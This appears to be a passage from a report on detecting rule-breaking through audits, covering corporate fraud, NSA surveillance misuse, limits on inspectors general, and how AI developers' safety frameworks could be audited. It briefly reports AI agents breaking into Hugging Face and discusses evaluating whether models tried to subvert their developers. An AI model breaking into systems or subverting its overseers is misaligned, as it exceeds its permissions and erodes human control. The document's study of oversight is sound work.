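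Misleading records may be one reason auditors don't notice more. Only 11% of the cases involved no attempt at concealment. The fraudster had created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. An auditor who selects a well-forged invoice for checking may still pass it.

A secret programme would probably receive fewer tips. About a third of the tips in ACFE's data came from outsiders such as customers, vendors and competitors, and these exposed roughly 15% of all the frauds, about as many as internal audit did. An interrogation site has no customers, and its contractors are usually bound to secrecy.

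Estimating how much fraud goes undetected requires a group of companies that suddenly come under much closer scrutiny. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious to avoid another Enron, while journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched these companies for further scandals.

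The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. It counted misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their misconduct. The detection rate in normal times is the rate at which misconduct surfaced among the other companies, divided by the rate among the former Andersen clients. For accounting restatements that went beyond clerical errors, these rates were about 5% and 14%, giving a detection rate of 0.34.

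Other measures of misconduct gave results from 0.29 to 0.52. The paper's best estimate, which combines restatements with securities fraud that auditors had exposed, is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. The paper treats this as an upper bound because even intense scrutiny will have missed some frauds, which would make the true number higher and the normal detection rate lower.

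Andersen's clients were probably no more prone to fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients were worse than average. When they repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the attention had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The estimate may still not be a true upper bound, because nervous new auditors may have demanded restatements for doubtful items that others would have let pass, which would make ordinary detection look worse than it was.

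"Fraud" also has a loose meaning here. The securities cases were settled out of court, so nobody proved intent, and a restatement may reflect a misjudgement. But this matters little for an audit, since auditors have to find departures whether or not anyone meant harm.

The one-third figure covers detection by anyone, including regulators, journalists and staff. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward both made people more likely to come forward.

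Multiplying ACFE's 15% by this one-third gives 5%, which would be a poor estimate of the share of frauds that internal audit finds, because ACFE's cases are mostly thefts from employers around the world, while the Andersen study concerns large US companies that misled investors. But the Andersen study makes it hard to believe that most serious misconduct is eventually discovered. These companies published audited accounts, and outsiders could make money by exposing them, yet about two-thirds of the misconduct seems to have gone undetected in normal times.

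### Deliberate misuse at the NSA

Secret programmes rarely publish anything comparable, but the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has released one small set of cases. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley dated 11 September 2013, the NSA's inspector general (2013) listed 12 substantiated instances since the start of 2003 of someone intentionally misusing the agency's surveillance powers. Most of those responsible had spied on partners, former partners or other people they knew. The letter also describes how nearly all of the cases were discovered.

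| How the case came to light | Cases | Time from misuse to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or review of system logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others |
| Own admission or polygraph | 5 | From under a year to seven years; not given in one case |
| Tip | 1 | About five years after the misuse began |
| Internal compliance office | 1 | By the year after the misuse began |
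| Not stated | 1 | Not given |

Audits did better here than in the fraud data, and they were fast. One member of the military searched for six e-mail addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system, and a review of the logs found the searches four days later. The review could find them because the system logged searches automatically, much as the badge reader logged entries at the laboratory.

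The audits missed violations that employees later admitted. One employee looked up his girlfriend's telephone number in 2004 and reported it in 2011, shortly before he was due to take a polygraph (lie-detector) test. Another monitored his girlfriend's calls for about a month in 2003, and this came out in 2005 during a polygraph and interview before he retired. In the longest case, an employee listened to foreign women's calls from about 1998 to 2003. This ended only because one of the women suspected him and told a colleague.

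The type of misuse seems to have affected whether audits found it. All four cases that audits found involved searches of communications the agency already held. In at least four of the cases that audits did not find, the employee had "tasked" a telephone number, instructing the system to start collecting its calls. With so few cases, this could be chance. A plausible explanation is that the agency routinely collects foreigners' calls, so a foreign number in the system looks normal unless the auditor knows that it belongs to, for example, the analyst's girlfriend.

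An NSA audit of May 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and the *Washington Post* reported in August 2013, recorded far more rule-breaking than the 12 cases, with 2,776 incidents in a single year at the agency's headquarters and other sites near Washington. News Sniffer's *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows* reports that an official cited the 12 cases when telling senators that press claims of thousands of privacy violations were "false and misleading".

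The 2,776 incidents were mostly unintentional, whereas the 12 are cases in which investigators established intent. The agency also had a separate channel for reporting violations, whether or not they were deliberate. NSA's *Report to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board* (2013) was one of a series of quarterly reports on substantiated breaches of law, regulation or policy. Citing the 12 cases therefore doesn't answer a claim about violations in general, and it is also wrong to treat all 2,776 incidents as spying on girlfriends.

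Reviewers have to judge an analyst's motive to decide whether an improper search was deliberate or a mistake, and an analyst who meant to do it has good reason to say he mistyped. If the reviewer believes him, the reviewer records a deliberate departure as an error. Emptywheel's blog post *NSA's Inspector General Appears to Be Disappearing 299 Deliberate Violations a Year* (2013) puts the number of deliberate cases far above the inspector general's count of about one a year. Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "deliberate", since someone can knowingly skip a required step without wanting to spy on anyone.

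Neither count can include misuse that nobody noticed, so the four audit cases out of 12 do not mean that audits find a third of all misuse. Nor can we estimate the total by treating audits and polygraphs as two independent reviews, because the formula divides by the number of cases that both found, which is zero. Both could have found the same case only if people whom the auditors had caught later took a polygraph as though nothing had happened, but by then they had usually lost their access or their job.

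An agency could measure its auditors' performance more directly by planting departures. A few trusted officials would task numbers without a valid purpose and make improper searches, using test accounts and invented targets, and the agency would count how many of these the auditors reported. If they reported 14 of 20, s would be about 0.7 for departures of that kind. The test is informative only if the auditors don't know which records are planted and the officials conceal their actions about as well as a real offender would.

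## Independence and access inside secret programmes

The NSA's auditors found four cases of deliberate misuse because they could read the logs of a secret system, and the public knows about them because the agency's inspector general described them in a letter to a senator. An inspector general who feared for his job might not have sent that letter. The fifth premise therefore requires both that auditors can get the evidence and that they are free to report it. US law gives inspectors general considerable access and independence, but it lets the officials they audit withdraw some of this when the work is secret.

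### What the law gives inspectors general

The Inspector General Act gives an inspector general the right to see the agency's records on the programmes under review and to subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders. Most inspectors general cannot compel anyone to testify, so an employee who has resigned can usually refuse an interview. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §408*, the Defense Department's inspector general can also subpoena witnesses after giving the attorney general seven days' notice, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena.

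Every six months the inspector general reports to the head of the agency, who must forward the report to Congress and may add comments but not rewrite it. If the inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the head has seven days to forward it to Congress. A company's internal auditors have no such route, so a finding that their board ignores normally goes no further.

Kaiser (1989) explained in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* that the CIA was the last major federal agency without a statutory inspector general when Congress created the post in late 1989. The new office had more autonomy than the administrative one it replaced, which had inspected MKULTRA, but less than its counterparts in other agencies. The intelligence agencies as a group have a separate inspector general, under the director of national intelligence. As PolicyRisk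 summarises the law, this inspector general has direct access to the director, to employees and contractors, and to all the records the work requires, and nobody can refuse a record merely because it is classified.

### The power to stop an audit

The CIA statute, published on the US government's GovInfo site, puts the agency's inspector general under the director's "general supervision". The director can prohibit any audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena if the director decides this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests", according to Justia's copy of the law. The director must then send the congressional intelligence committees a classified explanation within seven days, and the inspector general may comment on it. *50 U.S. Code § 3033* (2019), published by the Legal Information Institute, gives the director of national intelligence the same power over the inspector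 general for the intelligence agencies as a group.

The secretary of defense can stop an audit only if it requires access to certain kinds of information. The law's text on GovInfo lists sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some criminal investigations, and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The last category is broad enough to cover most secret programmes. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days when the secretary uses this power, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give reasons.

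Several other departments have versions of this rule. The attorney general can stop an audit but must give the inspector general written reasons, according to CustomsMobile. The secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security have similar powers, according to provisions on GovInfo and PolicyRisk. Under a section reproduced by PolicyRisk, the energy secretary can withhold nuclear secrets and intelligence from the inspector general, and an audit of a weapons laboratory could hardly continue without that information.

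These powers have a real justification, because an auditor's questions can themselves spread a secret, and if the secret is the identity of an informant in a hostile country, someone may die. The duty to explain a prohibition to Congress also discourages directors from using the power merely to avoid embarrassment. But the duty applies only to formal prohibitions. A director can informally discourage the inspector general from auditing a programme, and an inspector general who expects a refusal may never propose the audit. A count of formal prohibitions would therefore understate how often secrecy keeps auditors away, perhaps by a lot.

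### Programmes the auditor does not know about

A right to all records is useful only to an auditor who knows what to ask for. Each of the most sensitive US programmes has its own list of people who are allowed to know about it. Even someone with a security clearance cannot see the documents unless they are on the list, and officials add a person only if they think that person needs the information. People on the list are not allowed to discuss the programme with anyone else, and for some programmes they must not even confirm that it exists.

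Suppose the toxin laboratory had a third store that only eight people knew about. The auditors ask for the logs of every toxin store, and the records clerk, who is not one of the eight, sends the logs of the two she knows about. Nobody has lied to the auditors or refused them anything, and they believe they have every log. If someone had refused, they could at least have complained to the ministry or noted the gap in their report.

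The NSA's inspector general also learned late of a secret programme. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the agency to collect certain communications without the usual court orders, and the White House tightly controlled who could know. The inspector general was not given access until August 2002, about ten months later. At the CIA, Helgerson learned of the interrogation programme about three months after the coercive interrogations began. Neither inspector general knew of the programme at his agency in its early months, when the rules were newest and least settled.

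One remedy is to give the inspector general a complete register of secret programmes, even if it contains little more than code names and budgets. The auditors would not learn what a programme does, but they could ask for access to it and would know if someone refused. The register would still omit any programme that officials had started without telling whoever keeps it, and unauthorised programmes are especially likely to be missing for this reason. Spending records might reveal some of these, as they did with MKULTRA.

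### The FBI's records, 2010 to 2016

For several years the FBI's lawyers contested the right of the Justice Department's inspector general to specific records he wanted from the bureau. The FBI had generally handed over such records until 2010, when its general counsel's office decided that other laws protected three kinds from the inspector general: grand jury evidence, the contents of wiretaps, and credit information obtained with national security letters. The dispute affected several reviews, including one of how the department had detained people as material witnesses, for which the auditors wanted grand jury evidence.

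The inspector general usually got the records in the end, because the attorney general or the deputy attorney general gave permission for particular reviews on the ground that they would help the department. But these officials led the department under review and could have refused. FBI lawyers also went through files to remove protected material before the auditors saw them, which caused long delays. An auditor who receives a file this way has to trust that the lawyers removed only what they said they had.

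In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, largely agreed with the FBI's reading of the law. It concluded that the department could share the three kinds of record for most, but not all, of the inspector general's reviews. It also found that the general right to "all records" in the 1978 Act was not explicit enough to override specific secrecy laws. Horowitz, by then the inspector general, objected strongly. If the opinion stood, lawyers in the department would have to decide whether each review qualified, and other agencies could use the same reasoning to protect other kinds of record.

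Congress reversed the opinion with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law in December 2016. The Act entitles inspectors general to timely access to their agencies' records regardless of other laws, unless a provision passed by Congress expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access. This invalidated the FBI's argument, because none of the three secrecy laws mentions inspectors general. The powers to stop an audit remained in force because the provisions that grant them do mention inspectors general.

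The dispute shows that an access clause may not guarantee auditors prompt access. The words "all records" had been in the Act since 1978, and for more than 30 years they seemed to settle what auditors could see. But the FBI held the records, so its lawyers were able to delay the auditors by reinterpreting those words, and Congress took six years to overrule them.

### The CIA's inquiry into its inspector general

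In October 2007 newspapers reported that Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, had ordered an inquiry into the work of Helgerson's office. Robert Deitz, a lawyer and close aide to Hayden, led it. Officers had complained that Helgerson's investigators were biased against people who had worked on detention and interrogation, and that some investigations dragged on for years while officers' careers stalled.

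These complaints deserve some sympathy, because an auditor can be unfair, and an officer who did what headquarters told him has good reason to resent three years under suspicion. But Hayden could have sent them to a council of inspectors general, which already had a committee to examine complaints against its members. Critics, including a former inspector general of the CIA, pointed out that the law allowed the inspector general to investigate the director. If the director can respond by investigating the inspector general, the inspector general has a reason to go easy on him.

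In early 2008 Hayden told staff that Helgerson had agreed to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints and an officer to check the quality of his office's work, and to give people under investigation more chance to respond. These look like reasonable protections, and the toxin laboratory's managers used a right of reply to correct a mistake about the badge reader. The public record does not show that the inquiry stopped or softened any investigation. The inquiry came too late to affect the Special Review of 2004, and the Senate committee's finding that the CIA had impeded Helgerson rests mostly on other conduct. Any effect would have been on later decisions by his staff not to open investigations, which leave no record.

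### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general on 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department.

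A president has always been able to dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason, but the law restricts how. Congress amended that law in 2022, after Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime. The government argued that the president could dismiss inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions" because the notice rule was in a separate sentence from the removal power, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*.

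On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Act but declined to reinstate any of the fired inspectors general. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not "irreparable harm" and that the president could lawfully dismiss them again after giving notice. She postponed deciding whether they could claim other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

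The Supreme Court ruled for the president on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can no longer restrict the president to removing the commissioners "for cause". The ruling does not settle the inspectors general's case, because the 2022 amendment limits the procedure for dismissing them, not the grounds. But it strengthens the government's position. The majority held that officers who exercise executive power must be removable at will, and requiring the president to wait and give reasons arguably restricts removal at will. In July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for the next stage, in which both sides planned to ask for judgment without a trial. Even if the former inspectors general win, they are unlikely to get their jobs back.

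The notice rule therefore protects inspectors general much less than it seemed to in 2022. It was useful because it gave Congress a month to ask questions and the inspector general a month to finish a report. Judging by this case, a president who ignores the rule will lose in court, but the lawsuit will take more than a year and the inspector general will not be reinstated.

By June 2026 Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general, and in 2025 his administration had put funding for their council on hold (Newhouse 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and inspectors general were producing fewer reports (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms 2026) also describes cancelled reports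 and deleted web pages.

Fewer reports could reflect fewer staff, vacant posts, or reluctance to publish, and these have different effects on detection. If the ministry's auditors lost 19% of their capacity and read about 1,730 records instead of 2,140, their chance of finding at least one solitary opening would fall only modestly, from 95% to about 91%. Reluctance could reduce detection much more, because an office that avoids a subject altogether finds nothing there. Auditors may also receive fewer tips. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that lawmakers from both parties feared the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers. It is too early to measure this, and it may never be possible, because undetected departures do not appear in any statistics.

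### An experiment on auditors' independence

These cases suggest that dependence distorts audits but cannot show by how much, because nobody knows what a more independent auditor would have reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) came much closer to measuring the effect in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment run over two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to hire a private auditor to measure and report their emissions. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the likely cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably inventing them.

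Of the 473 plants in the sample, 233 were randomly assigned to the new system and 240 stayed in the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

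In the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, with 73% of all plants just below it, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

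About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements, since a plant could still have bribed its auditor. The researchers also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

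### How far the result carries over

An inspector general does not compete for customers, and his salary does not depend on what he finds. But the people he audits can still affect his future by supervising him, investigating him or urging a president to dismiss him. The experiment gives some reason to expect this kind of pressure to distort reports. It gives no basis for expecting an 80% improvement, because the Gujarat market was unusually corrupt and had a lot of room to improve. Outside evaluators chosen and paid by an AI developer resemble the Gujarat auditors more closely than an inspector general does.

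The experiment also tested whether auditors would report violations honestly much more than whether they could find them. A plant's chimney is in plain view, the instruments are standard, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. An auditor needed a day on site and an incentive to report honestly. An honest auditor may not know that a secret programme exists, and nobody can repeat an interrogation to check whether the first auditor described it correctly. A second reviewer can reread the files, as the Justice Department inspector general's staff did at the FBI, but only for conduct that left records.

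Random assignment would probably also have greater drawbacks in a secret programme. A pollution auditor can move easily between textile mills, but an auditor new to an intelligence agency may need a year to learn which office approves what and where the cables go. Being close to the people they audit also helps auditors get cooperation. The CIA's deputy director for operations might not have told Helgerson about the interrogation programme if he had seen Helgerson as an enemy. The Senate committee was far more independent, but it interviewed none of the participants.

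The evidence for closeness is weaker than the evidence for independence because it consists of a few cases and no experiments. The MI5 investigation also counts against closeness, since investigators on good terms with their colleagues believed a lie. Still, an organisation can combine the two. It can staff the audit team with people who know the programme, and let someone outside the programme decide what to audit, how to word the report and whether the chief auditor keeps the job. US law on inspectors general roughly follows this design, but the powers to prohibit audits and dismiss inspectors general weaken it.

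### From a finding to a correction

Auditors can detect a departure without reporting it, or report one that nobody corrects. Outsiders see only the published findings, so they cannot distinguish an agency whose auditors find little from one whose auditors find everything but publish little.

Staff at the regulator in Gujarat believed the readings in the old audits were unreliable, so their review of the reports was mostly a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up. An honest auditor under that system would have had very little effect on pollution. Honest reports became useful because the regulator already punished plants when it had evidence it trusted. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of plants had their water or electricity cut off as punishment at least once.

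In 2014 the CIA's inspector general, by then David Buckley, found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to computers that the Senate committee was using for its study of the interrogation programme. He reported this to Congress, and the agency released a summary. The CIA then set up an accountability board, which recommended no discipline for any of the five, partly because the agency and the committee had never clearly agreed on who could look at what. The board may have been right about the employees, but the uncertain rule was enough to stop anyone from acting on a finding that the inspector general had been able to reach despite it.

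## What an auditor can check at an AI developer

An auditor at an AI developer may face rules as unclear as the one that kept the CIA's accountability board from disciplining anyone. The companies have written a good deal about how they handle dangerous models, but much of it leaves decisions to the judgement of whoever is in charge, so little that person does would count as a departure from the rules.

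The main documents are the safety frameworks. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. California law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a departure can now have legal consequences.

### The frameworks in late 2026

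Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, which safeguards are in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, normally see the report only afterwards, but they must approve it themselves if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

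The policy does not list tests that a model must pass. Anthropic says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous. The policy is more definite about some safeguards. For example, it requires Anthropic to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests at least as robust as the first ones it introduced.

Anthropic's Risk Report must cover a model that only employees use if the company has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to do so. Apart from the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, the main control on internal use is therefore that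 the company must explain its decision afterwards.

An auditor would take much of the benchmark from the Risk Reports rather than the policy. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow the description or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations". Staff may therefore change a safeguard without breaking the policy if someone reports the change. An auditor would have to look for changes that nobody reported and argue that they were noteworthy.

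OpenAI's rules are harder to establish because the company has been rewriting them. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

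OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI also writes that it monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, and considers training without live internet access the responsible approach.

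These statements are fairly concrete, and an auditor could test several of them against network settings and monitoring logs. But a public description of current practice is not a rule against anyone inside the company changing it. The auditor would need the internal instruction behind each statement, with its date and the name of whoever adopted it. The post is also vague about approval. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, so a decision that skipped the group would not be a departure under that wording.

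Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR examined, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless mitigated. The framework covers misuse, automated AI research, and misalignment, where a model might act against its developers' intentions. It leaves approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so an auditor would find it hard to show that the wrong people had approved something.

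The companies have also announced temporary limits on themselves. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI writes that it has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but only someone with access to its computing records can check whether training has stopped.

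### Three clauses as benchmarks

Anyone can easily check whether Anthropic meets its duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, because the reports are dated. Anthropic must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. An auditor inside the company could check this almost as easily, because the system that stores the report should show who had access.

An auditor could check only part of Anthropic's clause on newly dangerous internal models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. If the determination is dated, the auditor can check whether Anthropic published in time. But the policy sets no deadline for reaching a determination. If staff had worrying test results in March and nobody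 drew the conclusion until June, Anthropic could publish in early July and still be on time. The auditor could prove that the results existed in March, but not that anyone had broken the rule.

A clause on outside testing gives the auditor no standard to check against. It requires each Risk Report to document evaluations conducted "internally and by external parties as appropriate". Suppose an auditor finds that outside evaluators spent eight weeks on one model and never saw another, and the manager responsible tells her that outside testing of the second model was not appropriate. The two models may have been nearly identical, or the release date may have been close. The records may show which explanation is more likely, but neither would make the decision a departure, because the clause permits any amount of outside testing that someone at Anthropic considers appropriate, including none.

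The invented laboratory would have had the same problem if its procedure had required only "adequate supervision". A small change would give auditors a benchmark without removing the discretion. The policy could require a named person to record, before release, whether outside testing was appropriate and why. An auditor still could not overrule the judgement, but she could report that nobody had made it, or that someone had written the record after the release.

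Some developers have moved in the other direction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares successive versions of two frameworks. Google DeepMind had written that a model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In the next version, the company changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". An auditor who found no update after a year could have asked whether the company had broken the earlier rule, but a missing update is consistent with the later one. xAI similarly changed "would" to "may" in many places between February and August 2025. For example, it had committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but later wrote only that it may do so.

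The companies have a reasonable case for flexibility, because models change quickly and a test written into a policy two years ago may reveal little about a new model. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may simplify its public document while making its internal rules stricter. An auditor with access to the internal rules could check against them, which is one advantage an internal auditor has over anyone limited to the published text.

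Even a precise clause is of little use without records. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for things such as concerning behaviour by employees, a state it calls "eyes on everything". These logs would give auditors far more to work with than the FBI's auditors had. However, the plan is one of several goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", so failing to build the logs would be a missed target rather than a departure.

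### Who checks compliance now

Anthropic's policy requires the company to review its own implementation of the policy regularly and to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept the main procedural commitments. Staff can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company must investigate these reports promptly, protect the people who make them, and update the board on them every quarter.

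The policy does not state who carries out the internal review. If the Responsible Scaling Officer's own staff do it, the review would not meet the Institute of Internal Auditors' standard of independence, because that officer also interprets the policy's wording, oversees its implementation and approves release decisions, and so could end up judging their own decisions. Staff can send reports to alternative recipients, which is a sensible response to this problem but helps only if an employee notices something.

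Anthropic also relies on employees to notice when a public Risk Report leaves out too much, since many can compare it with the unredacted version. Until July 2026, its policy was to give the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy requires only that at least 200 see it, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. That is plausible, but the change probably also reduces the number of people who could recognise a misleading omission.

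At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions on model safety. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and did the day-to-day checking. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. An auditor would want to know whether it does, because its members are most likely to know whether colleagues completed the required tests.

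OpenAI has also set out plans for outside audits. According to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, they would cover, among other things, whether the company kept the conditions stated in its safety cases at every stage. That would be a compliance audit in the sense used here. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but the first work seems to concentrate on the models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists four claims that one assessor, Apollo Research, will examine, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. If a manager let colleagues use a model before its safety review, Apollo could confirm all four claims without learning of it.

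Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026). Whether they will check staff compliance depends on their scope, as it did for the auditors who never crossed the laboratory's courtyard.

### How the frameworks score on internal audit

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Two of the criteria concern audit:

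| Developer | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft did best because it places its framework under its ordinary corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors examine AI risks or only whether staff followed the steps. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises independent internal audits of compliance with its policy.

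These scores measure what companies have promised in one document. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are large listed companies, which normally have internal auditors. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention internal auditors, or at least does not give them a role. Amazon's auditors may therefore already check its AI safety work, or they may never have looked at it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

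They also gave less credit to promises that cover only compliance, because staff can follow every step and still leave a serious risk in place. That is a fair way to judge a whole safety programme, but a compliance audit is the right kind for detecting departures. Anthropic limits its annual outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is a reasonable way to check whether staff kept the rules, though it would be a poor test of whether the models are safe. The more worrying limit for this purpose is that the review covers only the "main" commitments, because somebody has to decide which those are.

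Anthropic's scores are based on an earlier version of its policy. Version 3.4 includes a regular internal review and an annual external one, but still does not establish an internal audit function that reports to the board, so by Stelling and colleagues' reasoning, Anthropic's 25% score would probably not rise much. OpenAI's score may change once the company finishes its new framework. Its November post mentions board oversight and safety reviews but describes no role for internal auditors.

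No developer scored above 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since made a partial commitment by allowing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about its conduct during the review. But such a review is mandatory only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a model capable of largely automating AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

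*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The case for internal auditors

Gomez and colleagues, who worked out how internal audit might operate at an AI developer, credit Schuett as among the first to argue that AI developers should have internal auditors. Internal auditors can continuously check the organisation around the models, with access that a company would be reluctant to give outsiders.

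Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether dangerous-capability tests are valid and whether filters work. At the system level, they check access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights, the files that contain the trained model. At the governance level, they check who approved a release, who could override a safeguard, and whether concerns reached the people meant to hear them.

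Model-level audits need scarce specialists, tend to delay releases, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the filters. Governance audits take fewer resources and stay valid for longer, because approval structures change slowly. They are also well suited to detecting departures by staff, since a manager who skips a required approval is breaking a governance rule, and an auditor can spot a missing signature on a release form without understanding how the model works.

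A signature is weak evidence on its own, however, as the FBI's Woods files showed. Suppose a release form states that the required tests were complete on 3 May. To find out whether they were, the auditor needs the dated logs of the test runs, and perhaps a specialist to explain which runs count. Gomez and colleagues list four kinds of information that auditors might see:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
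- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, code and evaluation results

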